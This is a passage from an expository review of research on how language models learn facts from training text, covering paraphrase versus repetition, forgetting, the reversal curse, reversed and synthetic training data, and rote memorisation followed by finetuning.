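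Because the training text stayed the same, these gains support the idea that an easy shortcut holds back better learning, but they are much smaller than the gains from referencing text. Training only the lowest third of the layers did not help overall, which suggests that the model can learn co-occurrence there too when the other layers aren't trained. The layers therefore don't separate the two kinds of knowledge cleanly.

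### Transplanting parts of a trained model

Shortcuts through other facts can't be the only cause, because Behnia and colleagues found a similar failure with sequences that each contain a single fact. When templates put the fact in different positions, a fact that appears in only one template always starts at the same position. The model may then learn to respond to the fact's first token only in that position, which would be another kind of shortcut.

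Behnia and colleagues argue that the problem arises during training. The network is large enough to recall every fact in every template, and a model that did so would also reach the lowest possible loss on the low-variety text. But training on that text often fails to find this solution. To see which parts of the network are responsible, they took components from a model trained with each fact in nine templates and put them into models trained with each fact in only one.

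In one experiment, researchers froze the body of a low-variety model and retrained only its output layer, which turns the final internal state into probabilities for the next token. Retraining this layer on varied data barely improved recall in new templates, so the problem already lay in the internal state. In the reverse experiment, they froze the body of the high-variety model and retrained only its output layer on low-variety data, and recall in new templates was perfect. When they let the low-variety data change the body as well, performance dropped.

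The researchers then transplanted single components into models trained on the low-variety text. The token embeddings, which represent each token at the input, and the attention patterns each enabled the model to put a fact token in the right place but not to choose the right one. The output layer alone did not restore recall, but combining it with the embeddings or the attention patterns raised recall.

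Unlike the probes, these transplants are causal evidence, and they complicate the first account. In the biography experiments, the deciding factor seemed to be whether the model attaches a fact to the name. In this much simpler setting, a good internal representation of the input was not enough, because the model also had to learn a matching output layer. The transplants also help explain why the most widely spread facts took longest to learn, since the delay disappeared when the researchers supplied a trained output layer.

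## How many times must a fact be seen, and do exact repeats count?

In Behnia and colleagues' experiment, the facts that appeared in the most templates took longest to learn, so varied wording may not help a model learn a fact that appears only a few times in training. To find out how many exposures a model needs, researchers have to separate the total number of exposures, the number of distinct wordings, and the spacing between exposures, measured in training steps. In each step, the training program processes a batch of texts and updates the model's weights once. The table gives a starting schedule for the Pangolin sentence and three variations that each change one of these quantities.

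| Schedule | Exposures | Distinct wordings | Steps between exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting schedule | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| More wordings | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Shorter spacing | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| More exposures | 100 | 1 | 100 |

The starting schedule takes 900 steps from the first exposure to the last, while the one with 100 exposures takes 9,900. Fitting 100 exposures into 900 steps would put them about 9 steps apart. In ordinary pretraining, more frequent facts therefore also come at shorter intervals, and counting how often each fact occurs isn't enough to show whether frequency or spacing helped. There is also no sharp point at which a model has learned a fact. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) treats recall as a function of how often the model has seen the fact, without setting a threshold.

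### Bits of knowledge

In 2024, Allen-Zhu and Li used their invented biographies to measure how many bits of knowledge small models can store. Choosing between two equally likely options takes one bit, and choosing among n takes log₂ n bits. A birth city takes 7.6 bits because there are 200 possible cities, and a birth date takes 16 because there are 67,200 possible dates. University, major, employer and a choice of pronoun bring the total to 47.6 bits per person. The place of work adds nothing, since it follows from the employer. Partial knowledge also counts, so a model that has narrowed a birth city down to two equally likely candidates has stored 6.6 of the 7.6 bits.

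They trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters on facts about up to 10 million people. The best models stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact and about 1 bit after 100, so ten times as many exposures only doubled the amount stored. The facts about the 100,000 people in the earlier experiments amount to about 5.8 million bits, including their names. A model with little more than 3 million parameters could hold that much, and the main model in those experiments had 124 million.

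In these runs, every exposure had new wording, so the number of exposures and the number of wordings rose together. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained models on a single fixed biography of each person, repeated 1,000 times, and these models stored only slightly less. But in the earlier study, models trained on biographies of this kind answered just 4.4% of questions correctly. For models trained only on biographies, exact repeats therefore help storage almost as much as reworded exposures do, but they barely help extraction.

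The number of exposures a fact needs also depends on the rest of the training text. In another experiment, seven eighths of the tokens came from biographies of 100 million other people, each of whom appeared less than once on average. After 100 exposures, models trained with this filler stored about a twentieth as much of the useful knowledge as models trained without it. Even after 1,000 exposures, they stored slightly less than the models without filler had stored after 100.

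The loss seems to come from the filler's constant stream of new facts. The filler also put the useful biographies eight times further apart, but spacing alone can't explain the loss, because the models lost no capacity when the researchers kept the same spacing and used filler about only 1,000 people, repeated over and over. Starting every useful biography with a special token, comparable to the name of a reliable website, reduced the 20-fold loss to a twofold one.

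### Ten copies or ten paraphrases

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tested far fewer exposures in models that had already learned ordinary language. They took partly trained 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo, an open model, and continued pretraining them on the usual data. They added 120 passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars under a statesman called Zorgon. Each passage appeared once, ten times in the same words, or ten times in different words, with 100 training steps between exposures. The two conditions with ten exposures match the first two rows of the table above.

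The researchers measured the probability the model assigned to the last phrase in three kinds of sentence: one copied from the passage, a paraphrase of it, and a new sentence that combined several facts. Each exposure to the passage raised all three probabilities, most for the copied sentence and least for the combined facts. The probabilities fell again as ordinary training continued. Ten exact copies of the passage raised all three more than ten paraphrases did, but the gains from copies faded faster. About 1,000 steps after the last exposure, the probabilities were similar for both methods.

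Exact repeats thus helped with paraphrased sentences too. The apparent conflict with the biography experiments may arise because this test was easier. A paraphrased sentence about Mars and its political reforms still contains many cues to "Zorgon's leadership", while a biography question gives only a name and an attribute. Chang and colleagues also did not check what the models would write, and a phrase can become ten times more likely but still be too unlikely to appear in an answer.

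In their formula for forgetting, the model loses a fraction a · log(t₂/t₁) of its peak gain between t₁ and t₂ steps after the peak. For copied sentences in the 7-billion-parameter model, after 500 billion tokens of pretraining, a was 0.25 with exact repeats and 0.21 with paraphrases. The evidence that paraphrases slow forgetting is weak for the most trained version, which had seen 1.5 trillion tokens. In that version, a was 0.21 with either method for paraphrased sentences, and combined facts faded faster after paraphrases (0.19) than after exact repeats (0.16).

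### A fact that fades between exposures

Suppose that a model gives "German" a probability of 1% after "The Pangolin chatbot answers in", and that each exposure adds 1 to the natural logarithm of this probability, multiplying it by about 2.7. Suppose also that the model loses a quarter of the gain it had accumulated by the last exposure for every tenfold increase in the number of steps since then (a = 0.25 with base-10 logarithms). The model then keeps 75% of that gain after 10 steps, 50% after 100 and none after 10,000.

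With 100 steps between exposures, the first gain of 1 has faded to 0.5 when the second exposure comes. The second raises it to 1.5, and the probability to 4.5%. The same calculation gives these probabilities immediately after each exposure:

| Steps between exposures | After the 1st | After the 2nd | After the 10th |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7% | 5.8% | 44% |
| 100 | 2.7% | 4.5% | 7.4% |
| 10,000 | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.7% |

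When exposures are 10 steps apart, they build on each other until "German" is a likely answer. At 100 steps apart, the gain levels off at 2, and further exposures only replace what the model has forgotten. At 10,000 steps apart, the model starts from 1% every time, so the gain never accumulates.

Chang and colleagues define the learnability threshold as the longest interval between exposures at which a model can still learn a fact. They suggest that models fail to learn rare facts because those facts appear at longer intervals. The example simplifies their findings, since the first exposure had the largest effect in their experiments. More importantly, they estimated the threshold by extending the forgetting curve to zero and never tested it by spacing the passages further apart. The results with repetitive filler also suggest that the threshold depends on what the model learns between exposures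 as well as on the length of the interval.

Batch size also matters. When Chang and colleagues reduced it from 2,048 texts to 128, each exposure had a larger effect but the model forgot faster. The estimated threshold, measured in tokens, became dozens of times shorter.

### Larger models and larger batches

The largest models in the 2024 studies had 7 billion parameters. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, continued pretraining OLMo-2 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They used 36 real documents, including computer science papers, court opinions and medical case reports, that were too recent to be in the models' original training data. They inserted these into the batch at every training step and filled the rest with general text.

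In a smaller experiment with six of the documents and a batch size of 64, exact repeats improved the 7-billion-parameter model's predictions of unstated conclusions for about 20 exposures. Performance then levelled off and fell sharply. When training cycled through the original and nine paraphrases instead, the improvement lasted for about 40 exposures. Paraphrases slightly harmed the 1-billion-parameter model's performance.

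The advantage of paraphrases over exact repeats on these conclusions almost disappeared at a batch size of 256. At 1,024, which is closer to ordinary pretraining, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about such conclusions barely rose after 100 steps, from 41.3% to 42.1% with exact repeats and 41.7% with paraphrases. Adding explanations in new genres raised it to 49.2% with the same number of tokens about the documents.

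Lee and colleagues suggest that large batches prevent overfitting because they contain more general text. They use this to explain why Chang and colleagues' results, at a batch size of 2,048, differ from those of the biography experiments, at 96. But this can only be part of the explanation, because Allen-Zhu and Li's models still answered poorly about people with one biography when half of the training sequences were ordinary text. Allen-Zhu and Li's questions were also harder than Chang and colleagues' test.

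The number of wordings is also an incomplete measure of variety. Jang and colleagues tested whether a model could supply facts as items in a list when it had only read them as statements. It succeeded 38% of the time when training presented 5% of the facts in several forms of request, with none of that 5% included in the test. When training instead added declarative paraphrases of the same 5%, it succeeded 0.3% of the time.

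Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, pretrained models from scratch on data that included varied documents stating 2,048 invented facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. In their validation runs, accuracy on multiple-choice questions was around chance with no exposures and rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so each further exposure added less than the one before.

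Seeing a fact in another language hardly counted. For a model with 360 million parameters trained on English and Arabic, an exposure in one language was worth 0.9% of an exposure in the language used for the test. At 7 billion parameters, the figure was 5.9%. Gaber and colleagues found the same failure to transfer between two copies of English that had separate tokens for every word, so differences in grammar and script can't be the only causes. French translations may have helped in the biography experiments because many names look the same in French and English and can share tokens.

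Developers try to remove duplicates from pretraining data, so exact repeats may not reach the model. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) reports that near-duplicates and paraphrased templates still get through. These contribute to verbatim memorisation at about 80% of the rate of exact copies, according to earlier work by Shilov and colleagues summarised in *Merlin* (2026).

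### The plateau before recall

How many exposures a model needs also depends on whether it has learned to look facts up by name. In Zucchet and colleagues' experiments, accuracy stayed flat while the models learned to do this, and the length of this plateau was almost proportional to the number of people in the dataset. With twice as many people, each one appears half as often, so the plateau ended after roughly the same number of biographies per person. This fits one of their proposed explanations, that a model has to see the same people several times before it can learn that birthplaces belong to individuals. They never repeated a biography word for word, so all of these exposures were restatements.

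The plateau was shorter when some people appeared more often than others, although too much imbalance led to overfitting. After the plateau, learning speed depended mainly on the people who appeared least often. Zucchet and colleagues therefore started training with a small group of people and added the rest later, which increased how much the model knew by the end. These results offer a partial explanation of the celebrity effect.

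A large pretrained model has presumably passed the plateau for common kinds of facts, which may be one reason tens of exposures had an effect in OLMo-2. However, adding facts later can make a model forget old ones. When Zucchet and colleagues finetuned a model on new people, its knowledge of the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in biographies of the old people only partly prevented this. Finetuning on a subset of the old people didn't cause such a collapse, which again suggests that models forget mainly because they are learning new facts.

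### When a new text changes unrelated answers

A few exposures can change a model's answers without giving it usable knowledge. In *How New Data Permeates LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained models on 1,320 short texts, one at a time. One text about hurricanes ended with the claim that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. Afterwards, the model also used "vermilion" for sand, polluted water and human skin, an effect the researchers call priming.

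They measured priming as the factor by which training raised the probability of the key word in unrelated prompts on the same theme, such as other questions about colours. The effect was strongest for surprising words. If the model had given the key word a probability below about one in a thousand in the original text, training usually made the word more likely in the other prompts too. This pattern was clear after only three exposures 20 steps apart, and it held for every spacing they tried from 1 to 50 steps. But the batches contained only eight texts, so each exposure made up a much larger share of its batch than in Chang and colleagues' experiments. Three exposures might have far less effect in ordinary pretraining.

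A model that can use the fact about joy answers "vermilion" when asked about joy and still describes sand as before, whereas a primed model has become more likely to say "vermilion" wherever a colour fits. Heinzerling and Inui's generic association is a similar failure. To tell priming from knowledge, researchers have to test prompts where the new word would be wrong. Chang and colleagues' main measure tracks only the probability of the right phrase, so priming could account for part of the rise they saw after each exposure.

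Sun and colleagues also showed that a model can memorise a text without most of the priming. They rewrote 48 of the texts that caused the most priming, adding intermediate explanations that made the key word less surprising. This reduced priming by a median of 75% in PaLM 2, a Google model, and by 50% in small Gemma and Llama models. Simple rewording reduced priming less. In a separate test on PaLM 2, they discarded the largest 8% of the changes to the weights, which reduced priming by a median of 96% and left memorisation of the text largely intact.

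## Which kinds of restatement help, and for which uses?

In Sun and colleagues' experiment, adding explanations reduced priming more than simple rewording did, so the kind of restatement can matter as well as the number. A restatement can change a fact's wording, its place in the text, the direction of the sentence or the genre. It can also draw a consequence or connect the fact to another one. The table applies each kind of restatement to "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and lists the tests each kind should help with most.

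| What changes | Example | Tests it should help with |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Pangolin, a chatbot, gives its replies in German." | Rewording, action |
| Order | A product profile of Pangolin that gives the language before the price and launch date instead of after them | Rewording |
| Direction | "The chatbot that answers in German is Pangolin." | Reversal |
| Genre | A forum post: "Tried Pangolin last night and had to dig out my school German." | Rewording, perhaps consequence |
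| Consequence | "Customers who read only Spanish need a translator to use Pangolin." | Consequence |
| Link to another fact | "The Hotel Brisa in Porto uses Pangolin, so its guests get replies in German." | Consequence, when a question combines facts |

A model can pass the completion test without any of these kinds of restatement. The entries for wording and order are based on the chatbot and biography experiments. The entry for direction follows from next-token prediction. Its example is the only one that puts the language before the name, so it is the only one that trains a model to predict "Pangolin" from "German".

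The effect of genre is hard to isolate because a writer who turns a statement into an advert or a forum post also changes the wording, and often implies the fact instead of stating it. For their bilingual experiments, Gaber and colleagues had a language model write 200 to 300 documents about each invented entity in each language, including blog posts, news items, adverts and forum replies. The documents averaged only about 20 tokens. The researchers wanted to imitate how facts appear in real corpora, and did not compare genres. Lee and colleagues found that texts in new genres helped where paraphrases had not, but those texts also explained the material.

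### Thirty paraphrases and no reversal

Paraphrase alone fails most clearly when a model has to recall a fact in the opposite direction from the one it was trained on. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, finetuned GPT-3 models on facts about invented celebrities. GPT-4 wrote the names and descriptions, and the researchers paired them at random. For 30 celebrities the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For another 30 the description always came first. A further 30 appeared in both orders, in separate documents, to show the models that such facts can be stated in either order.

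Every fact had 30 paraphrases in each order used for it, which made 3,600 documents in all. The researchers then tested the two one-directional groups, using questions and sentence openings that were not in the training text. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, gave these results:

| Order in training | Questions in the same direction | Questions in the reverse direction |
|---|---|---|
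| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% figure is low partly because the model had to reproduce a whole description exactly, which is harder than reproducing a name. Thirty paraphrases were therefore enough for extraction in the trained direction, but they did not help in the reverse direction. There, across four model sizes and three training runs of each, the correct name was never significantly more probable than a random name from the dataset. Changing the training settings, switching to a Llama model and enlarging the dataset to 40,000 documents did not help either.

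Berglund and colleagues suggest that this happens because training on "A is B" changes the weights to make B more probable after A, while nothing in the loss rewards making A more probable after B. People often state such facts in both orders, so an ideal learner might learn both from seeing one, but these models did not.

The same limit applied to instructions. The researchers trained Llama models on 1,100 rules that each paired a question with an answer, and for 1,000 of them also included the question followed by its answer. When the rules had the form "Answer [question] with [answer]", the models answered more than 80% of the other 100 questions correctly. When the rules had the same meaning but put the answer first, as in "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]", accuracy was below 7%, which the researchers attribute to chance.

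GPT-4 shows a similar asymmetry on real facts, though the evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often its training text stated each fact in each direction. Given ten attempts at each question, GPT-4 could name a parent of a famous person 79% of the time, but it could name the famous child of those same parents only 33% of the time. Later training that taught GPT-4 to avoid questions about private individuals may also have contributed to this gap, but Llama models without such training also named the parent much more often than the child.

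### Writing the fact backwards

The obvious remedy is text that states the fact in the other direction, but somebody has to write it. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) used a program to generate reversed text. They trained models on every text twice, once as written and once with its parts in reverse order. If the program keeps names intact and reverses everything else, "Daphne Barrington is the director of Quiet Harbour" becomes "Quiet Harbour of director the is Daphne Barrington". This isn't English, and the researchers compare it to a second language that the model learns alongside the first, but it makes the model predict the director from the film.

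One experiment with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model compared two ways of reversing texts about invented celebrities. The first kept names intact, and the second cut each text into random chunks of up to 25 tokens and reversed the order of the chunks.

| Finetuning text | Reversed questions, name first in training | Reversed questions, description first in training |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 0.0% | 4.0% |
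| Original and reversed, names intact | 89.7% | 6.0% |
| Original and reversed in random chunks | 99.0% | 70.0% |

The right-hand column shows why chunk size matters. Here the model has to produce a description, and a program that protects only names scrambles the descriptions, while random chunks sometimes leave a description whole. Accuracy on questions in the original direction hardly changed with either method.

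Golovneva and colleagues also tested whether a model can learn the general rule that such facts are reversible. In an artificial language, they trained a model on every pair in the forward direction and on half of the pairs in reverse. It answered every reversed question about the other half incorrectly. The third group of celebrities in the GPT-3 experiment had not helped either. These results suggest that each fact needs its own reversed statement, whereas for wording and order, varied biographies of some people made facts about others extractable.

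Even that may not be enough for every question. When Golovneva and colleagues applied their method to the synthetic biographies and mixed the questions into pretraining, the model could recover 99.0% of full names from all six attributes, up from zero. Given only the birth date, it still recovered none. Some people share a birth date, but a model that had learned everyone's date could still have named about half the people. The model probably learned the same shortcut as it did from the original biographies. The reversed text puts the name near the end, so the model can predict it from all the attributes together.

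The method has a smaller effect on real knowledge. The researchers pretrained two 1.4-billion-parameter models, one on 2 trillion tokens of ordinary text and the other on half of that text, both forwards and backwards. When asked to name the child of a given parent, the first model was right 0.9% of the time and the second 3.6%. Both scores are low because the models were small and had no finetuning.

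Other researchers changed the training objective instead of the text. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which is trained with a different objective, reached about 80% accuracy on a reversal task where Llama scored zero. The paper's finetuning method, BICO, raised Llama's score by about 70 points. This suggests that models need reversed text partly because they are trained to predict tokens in one direction. Training a model to fill in blanks doesn't always solve the problem, though, because Allen-Zhu and Li found the same failure in models like RoBERTa.

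### Writing out the inferences first

Reversing words by rule can't derive what follows from a text, so Lampinen and colleagues had a language model write out the consequences of the training text and added its output to the finetuning data. A local prompt asked for rephrasings and reversals of one sentence at a time, such as "zax are shorter than trillips" from "trillips are taller than zax". A global prompt supplied the whole training set and asked for everything that followed from combining one document with the rest.

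On the celebrity facts, finetuning with the added inferences brought the model to about the level it reached with the dataset in its prompt. The dataset of nonsense statements had 100 comparisons, each repeated ten times with different lead-ins, such as "Did you know that". For "femp are more dangerous than glon", the model had to say whether glon are less or more dangerous than femp. On this dataset, finetuning with the added inferences worked better than putting the statements in the prompt.

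Another dataset had 69 syllogisms. One training text contained the premises that all glon are yomp and all troff are glon, and the model then had to rank "All troff are yomp" above five other statements about troff and yomp. Putting the syllogisms in the prompt worked much better than plain finetuning, and finetuning with added inferences worked best overall.

The most realistic dataset described 110 categories of animals and objects, using real-world properties and relations but replacing the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words. The 2,200 training documents resembled short encyclopedia articles. Plain finetuning on these documents allowed some reversals. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that related facts may help the model answer. For example, a model trained on "birds include eagles" may choose "eagles are a type of bird" because it was also trained on the fact that eagles have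 wings. Adding inferences to the training data still improved results on reversals and syllogisms, often beyond those achieved by putting the documents in the prompt, and also helped with simple rewordings. Questions about categories for which the text gave only one fact remained difficult.

Adding inferences to the training data is an effective way to make facts usable, but these gains don't show that the finetuned model has become better at drawing inferences itself. Prompting for reversals will often produce the statement that a reversal question tests, and a list of logical consequences may include the conclusion of a syllogism. The finetuned model then only has to recognise a sentence it was trained on in similar words.

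The benefit was also less clear for procedures. In exploratory tests, the researchers taught Gemini an invented rule for transforming formulas. With eight training examples, comments naming the type of formula improved results when a program generated them, but not when a language model wrote them.

### Keeping restatements apart

Restatements of a fact can also help more when they appear in separate training texts. When Lampinen and colleagues split the augmented documents into single sentences and trained on each separately, results improved consistently. Without the augmentation, splitting sometimes made results worse. Their explanation is that a model learns little from a sentence if the text before it already makes that sentence likely. A model may therefore learn much less from ten paraphrases in a row than from ten paraphrases in ten documents, because it can predict the later ones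 by copying from the first.

*New News* (2025) reports a closely related effect, using invented but plausible news about mathematics, coding, scientific discoveries and other subjects. A model can answer the accompanying questions only if it has learned the news. The researchers had a model read each item and write paraphrases, implications, or questions and answers about it, then trained the model on this text. Training on its own questions and answers improved learning significantly. But the model learned less when the original news item came before the paraphrases or questions in the training text, an effect the researchers call contextual shadowing. The source text acts as a cue, giving the model the same shortcut as in the biographies.

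### Paraphrases and links between facts

When the source is long, a restatement can also connect facts that appear far apart in it. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, compared making such connections with plain rephrasing. They continued pretraining Llama 3 8B on different versions of a collection of 265 articles and short books (1.3 million tokens in total), then asked it 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the contents without showing it the texts.

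In their method, EntiGraph, GPT-4 Turbo first lists the important people, places and concepts in a book. It then writes a new text about how two or three of them relate to one another in that book, and repeats this for many combinations. A list of 30 entities gives 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, so the method can produce a lot of text without repeating a request. For the comparison, the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo rephrase the books repeatedly, using three fixed prompts.

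Before training, the model answered 39.49% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. Training on the original books made it slightly worse. With 455 million tokens of EntiGraph text, 350 times the length of the source, it reached 56.22%. Up to that point, each doubling of the number of tokens raised accuracy by about the same amount. Accuracy rose much more slowly with rephrased text, but the researchers stopped rephrasing at 38 million tokens, so their experiment doesn't show how much far more paraphrases would have helped.

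Yang and colleagues explain the trend with a simple mathematical model. The source states relations between some pairs of entities, such as A with B and B with C. A trained model knows only the pairs it has read, so it doesn't know how A relates to C until a new text says so. Each new text takes a random pair, finds a chain of stated relations between the two, and writes out how the starting entity relates to everything along the chain. If a missing pair has a chance a of appearing in any one text, the model has learned it after t texts with probability 1 − (1 − a)ᵗ. Averaged over pairs with different chances, accuracy is approximately

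Acc(t) = p + C · (1 − Σₖ μₖ (1 − aₖ)ᵗ)

where p is the share of pairs that the source states, μₖ is the proportion of missing pairs with chance aₖ, and C depends on how many pairs a chain connects.

Suppose some pairs have a 1% chance of appearing in each text and others a 0.01% chance. After 100 texts, the model has learned 63% of the common pairs but only 1% of the rare ones, which need 10,000 texts to reach 63%. Accuracy therefore rises quickly, then slowly, and levels off once the texts have covered every relation that follows from the source. This curve fits the measured accuracies well. However, the calculation treats restating a known pair as if it has no effect, so it can't be evidence that paraphrase has little value.

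### Letting the model choose how to study

In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to about 4 billion words of generated text for each method. They asked a model to propose ways of studying each document and then apply them, rather than fixing the kind of restatement in advance. The model might put historical events on a timeline, for example, or link a new fact about a person to known ones. They finetuned Llama 3.1 8B on the generated text and tested it with obscure questions based on Wikipedia and questions about companies' financial reports.

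| Training text | Wikipedia questions | Financial questions (finding information) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 3.9% |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9% | 18.4% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 43.9% |
| Questions and answers | 47.9% | 44.2% |
| Active Reading | 63.3% | 66.2% |
| None, but with the document in the prompt | 65.9% | 84.7% |

Paraphrases stopped helping early, which Lin and colleagues think is because a model can find only a limited number of ways to reword a document. Questions and answers did better on the Wikipedia test, though some of their benefit may come from practising the test's format. They also levelled off, while Active Reading was still improving at 4 billion words. Adding paraphrases and questions to the Active Reading text made almost no difference, probably because the model's own study methods already included both.

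The advantage shrank when questions needed more than retrieval. On the full set of financial questions, which includes numerical and logical reasoning, Active Reading reached 26.8%, against 44.4% for the untrained model with the documents in its prompt. Accuracy on the Wikipedia questions also fell substantially when Lin and colleagues added study texts covering 4 or 16 times as many other articles. They recovered it by raising the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights, and by mixing in more ordinary pretraining text.

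Lin and colleagues left EntiGraph out of their comparison because it had done worse than questions and answers in its developers' own tests. This leaves it unclear how much of Active Reading's benefit comes from choosing a method for each document. *SPA* (2026) suggests that a simpler approach may do as well. Its small, fixed set of prompts, based on research into human learning, matched or beat more complex methods on three benchmarks. The study also found that using reinforcement learning to improve the generated text can make the text less varied as its volume grows.

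### Variety without new text

If restatements help mainly by breaking up fixed cues, noise might provide some of the same benefit. Saito and colleagues doubled accuracy on the film summaries by randomly replacing tokens. *Latent Paraphrasing* (2024) perturbs the network's layers during training as a substitute for written paraphrases. *KItCAT* (2026) corrupts the input text and estimates that this is equivalent to having five to nine times as much training data. Its accuracy was highest when it combined corruption with written paraphrases, so noise only partly replaces them. Noise also can't state a consequence or connect two documents, which paraphrases do poorly too.

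### Does the writer add knowledge?

When a strong model writes the restatements, it may add knowledge of its own, and the trained model may improve because of that knowledge rather than the varied wording. Yang and colleagues considered this objection. GPT-4 answered 51.30% of their questions correctly without seeing the books, less than the 56.22% that the much smaller Llama model reached after training, so GPT-4's prior knowledge can't explain the whole result. It could explain part of it, since GPT-4 knew considerably more about the books than Llama did before training.

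GPT-4 also had each book in its prompt when it wrote the new texts, and it answered 86.09% of the questions when given the book. Its texts may contain conclusions that Llama would not have drawn. But Llama itself answered 60.35% when a search system gave it relevant passages from the books, so it could have got most of the trained model's correct answers from the source alone. The model writing the texts can also add mistakes. Yang and colleagues found none in the texts they checked by hand, but they warn that more difficult sources might lead to some.

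The Wikipedia results have a different weakness because Llama had almost certainly read those articles in pretraining, so Active Reading may partly have made stored facts easier to retrieve. Lampinen and colleagues used nonsense words, so neither the writer nor the trained model could have known the facts beforehand. The writer still works out the conclusions, though, so it may be helping with the reasoning. In *New News*, a model writes its own study text, which reduces that concern because no stronger model is involved. Yang (2026) likewise reports in *Continually self-improving AI* that a model can improve its general pretraining with text it generates itself, without learning from an existing assistant model, though this concerns broad ability more than particular facts.

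The strictest controls produce restatements without a writer. Templates and shuffling produced the gains in the biography experiments, and a mechanical rule produced the reversed celebrity facts. So for wording, order and direction, variety is enough without help from a stronger model. The effect of adding consequences and links between facts is harder to separate from the writer's contribution, because a person or model has to work them out before they can appear in the training text.

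## When is a single phrasing enough?

*Rote Learning Considered Useful* (Wu, Das and colleagues, 2026) found that if a model had already learned ordinary language, later finetuning could extract a fact it had memorised in a single phrasing. The fact did not have to be restated before or during memorisation. Allen-Zhu and Li's models, by contrast, could not answer questions about people with a single biography, even after training on it 1,350 times. Allen-Zhu and Li concluded that such a model stores facts in a disorganised way that prevents later finetuning from extracting them.

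### Memorising first and learning the meaning later

Wu and colleagues invented 100 facts for each of five relations, such as who wrote a book or who is someone's mother. In the first phase, a model repeatedly read each fact as a bare string such as "Gene Finley # Cody Ross", where # stands for a new, meaningless token. Each relation had its own token, shared by all its facts. In the second phase, they finetuned the model on ordinary questions, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?", for some or all of the facts. They then tested it on all the facts, using ten wordings that had not appeared in training.

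The table gives results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The first two rows, included for comparison, show results after training directly on ordinary sentences or questions.

| First phase, for every fact | Second phase | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary wording, ten times | None | 52% |
| Ten ordinary wordings, once each | None | 91% |
| Bare string, ten times | One wording, for 10 of every 100 facts | 58% |
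| Bare string, ten times | One wording, for 50 of every 100 facts | 76% |
| Bare string, ten times | Ten wordings, for 10 of every 100 facts | 89% |
| Bare string, ten times | Ten wordings, for all facts | 95% |

With ten exposures to each fact, varied wording worked far better than exact repeats. But the fifth row shows that most facts don't need varied wording of their own. The model must have correctly answered at least about 88% of the questions about the 90 facts it had read only as bare strings, even if it got every question about the ten facts from the second phase right. As with the celebrities in the biography experiments, varied text about some facts made others extractable. All eight models that Wu and colleagues tested, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, improved in the second phase.

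The method depends on thorough memorisation. In a separate test with facts about authors, the model could complete 48% of the strings after three passes over them, and it answered 35% of the reworded questions after the second phase. After six passes, these figures were 100% and 89%. Once the model had memorised the strings at least this well, it needed very little further training. After ten passes, for example, finetuning on one question about one fact brought accuracy on reworded questions to 75%. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024) found that finetuning on questions about poorly stored facts can teach a model to ignore the name and give a generic answer, even when it has stored the right one.

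The meaningless token also matters. When Wu and colleagues left it out and trained on pairs of names alone, the second phase did not make the right answer to reworded questions more likely. When they replaced the token with an ordinary sentence and then finetuned on a second sentence, the model learned the second but lost much of its ability to use the first, and it generated fewer correct answers to other wordings. The experiment therefore doesn't show that one ordinary sentence followed by a few questions is enough.

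The shortcut argument may explain why bare strings work. In "Gene Finley # Cody Ross", a model can use only the name and the token to predict the answer. The first phase therefore links the answer to the name, and the second only has to teach what the token means. Measurements of the model's internal states fit this account. The second phase made the state after the token more similar to the state after related questions (from 0.58 to 0.71, where 1 means the states point in the same direction), but no more similar to the state after unrelated text.

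The scores overstate how well the model understood the questions, because an answer counted as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in the output. Given only "Gene Finley", the model nearly always produced the right name after the first phase, although it gave that name almost no chance of coming next. Presumably it wrote the new token first and then completed the memorised string. After the second phase, it also produced the right name in 26% of cases when small talk followed the subject's name. Small talk is a weak control for generic association, since the model never had to tell one relation from another for the same person. When the model had to choose among 100 options, the second phase with one wording and 50 facts raised accuracy on reworded questions from 35% to 57%.

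Reversing facts and reasoning from them remained difficult. After memorising who was whose mother, the model trained on the reversed question for half of the pairs. It then chose the right answer for 26% of the others, up from zero. When it had to combine a fact about someone's mother with one about where a person had studied, accuracy rose from 14% without prior memorisation to 36% after 20 passes. The same model answered 95% of these questions correctly when both facts were in its prompt.

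Later finetuning can also change what a model infers from a memorised fact. Wu and colleagues had a model memorise 100 mother-child pairs, then finetuned it on statements that the mother was abusing the child in 50 of those pairs. The model extended the accusation to the other 50 pairs and still answered the original question about who the mother was.

### Routines for reading facts out

Wu and colleagues' models had an advantage over Allen-Zhu and Li's because they had already been trained on large amounts of text in which people state facts and use them. In *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) finetuned such a model on "John Doe lives in Tokyo". It could then answer "Japanese" when asked which language people in John Doe's city speak.

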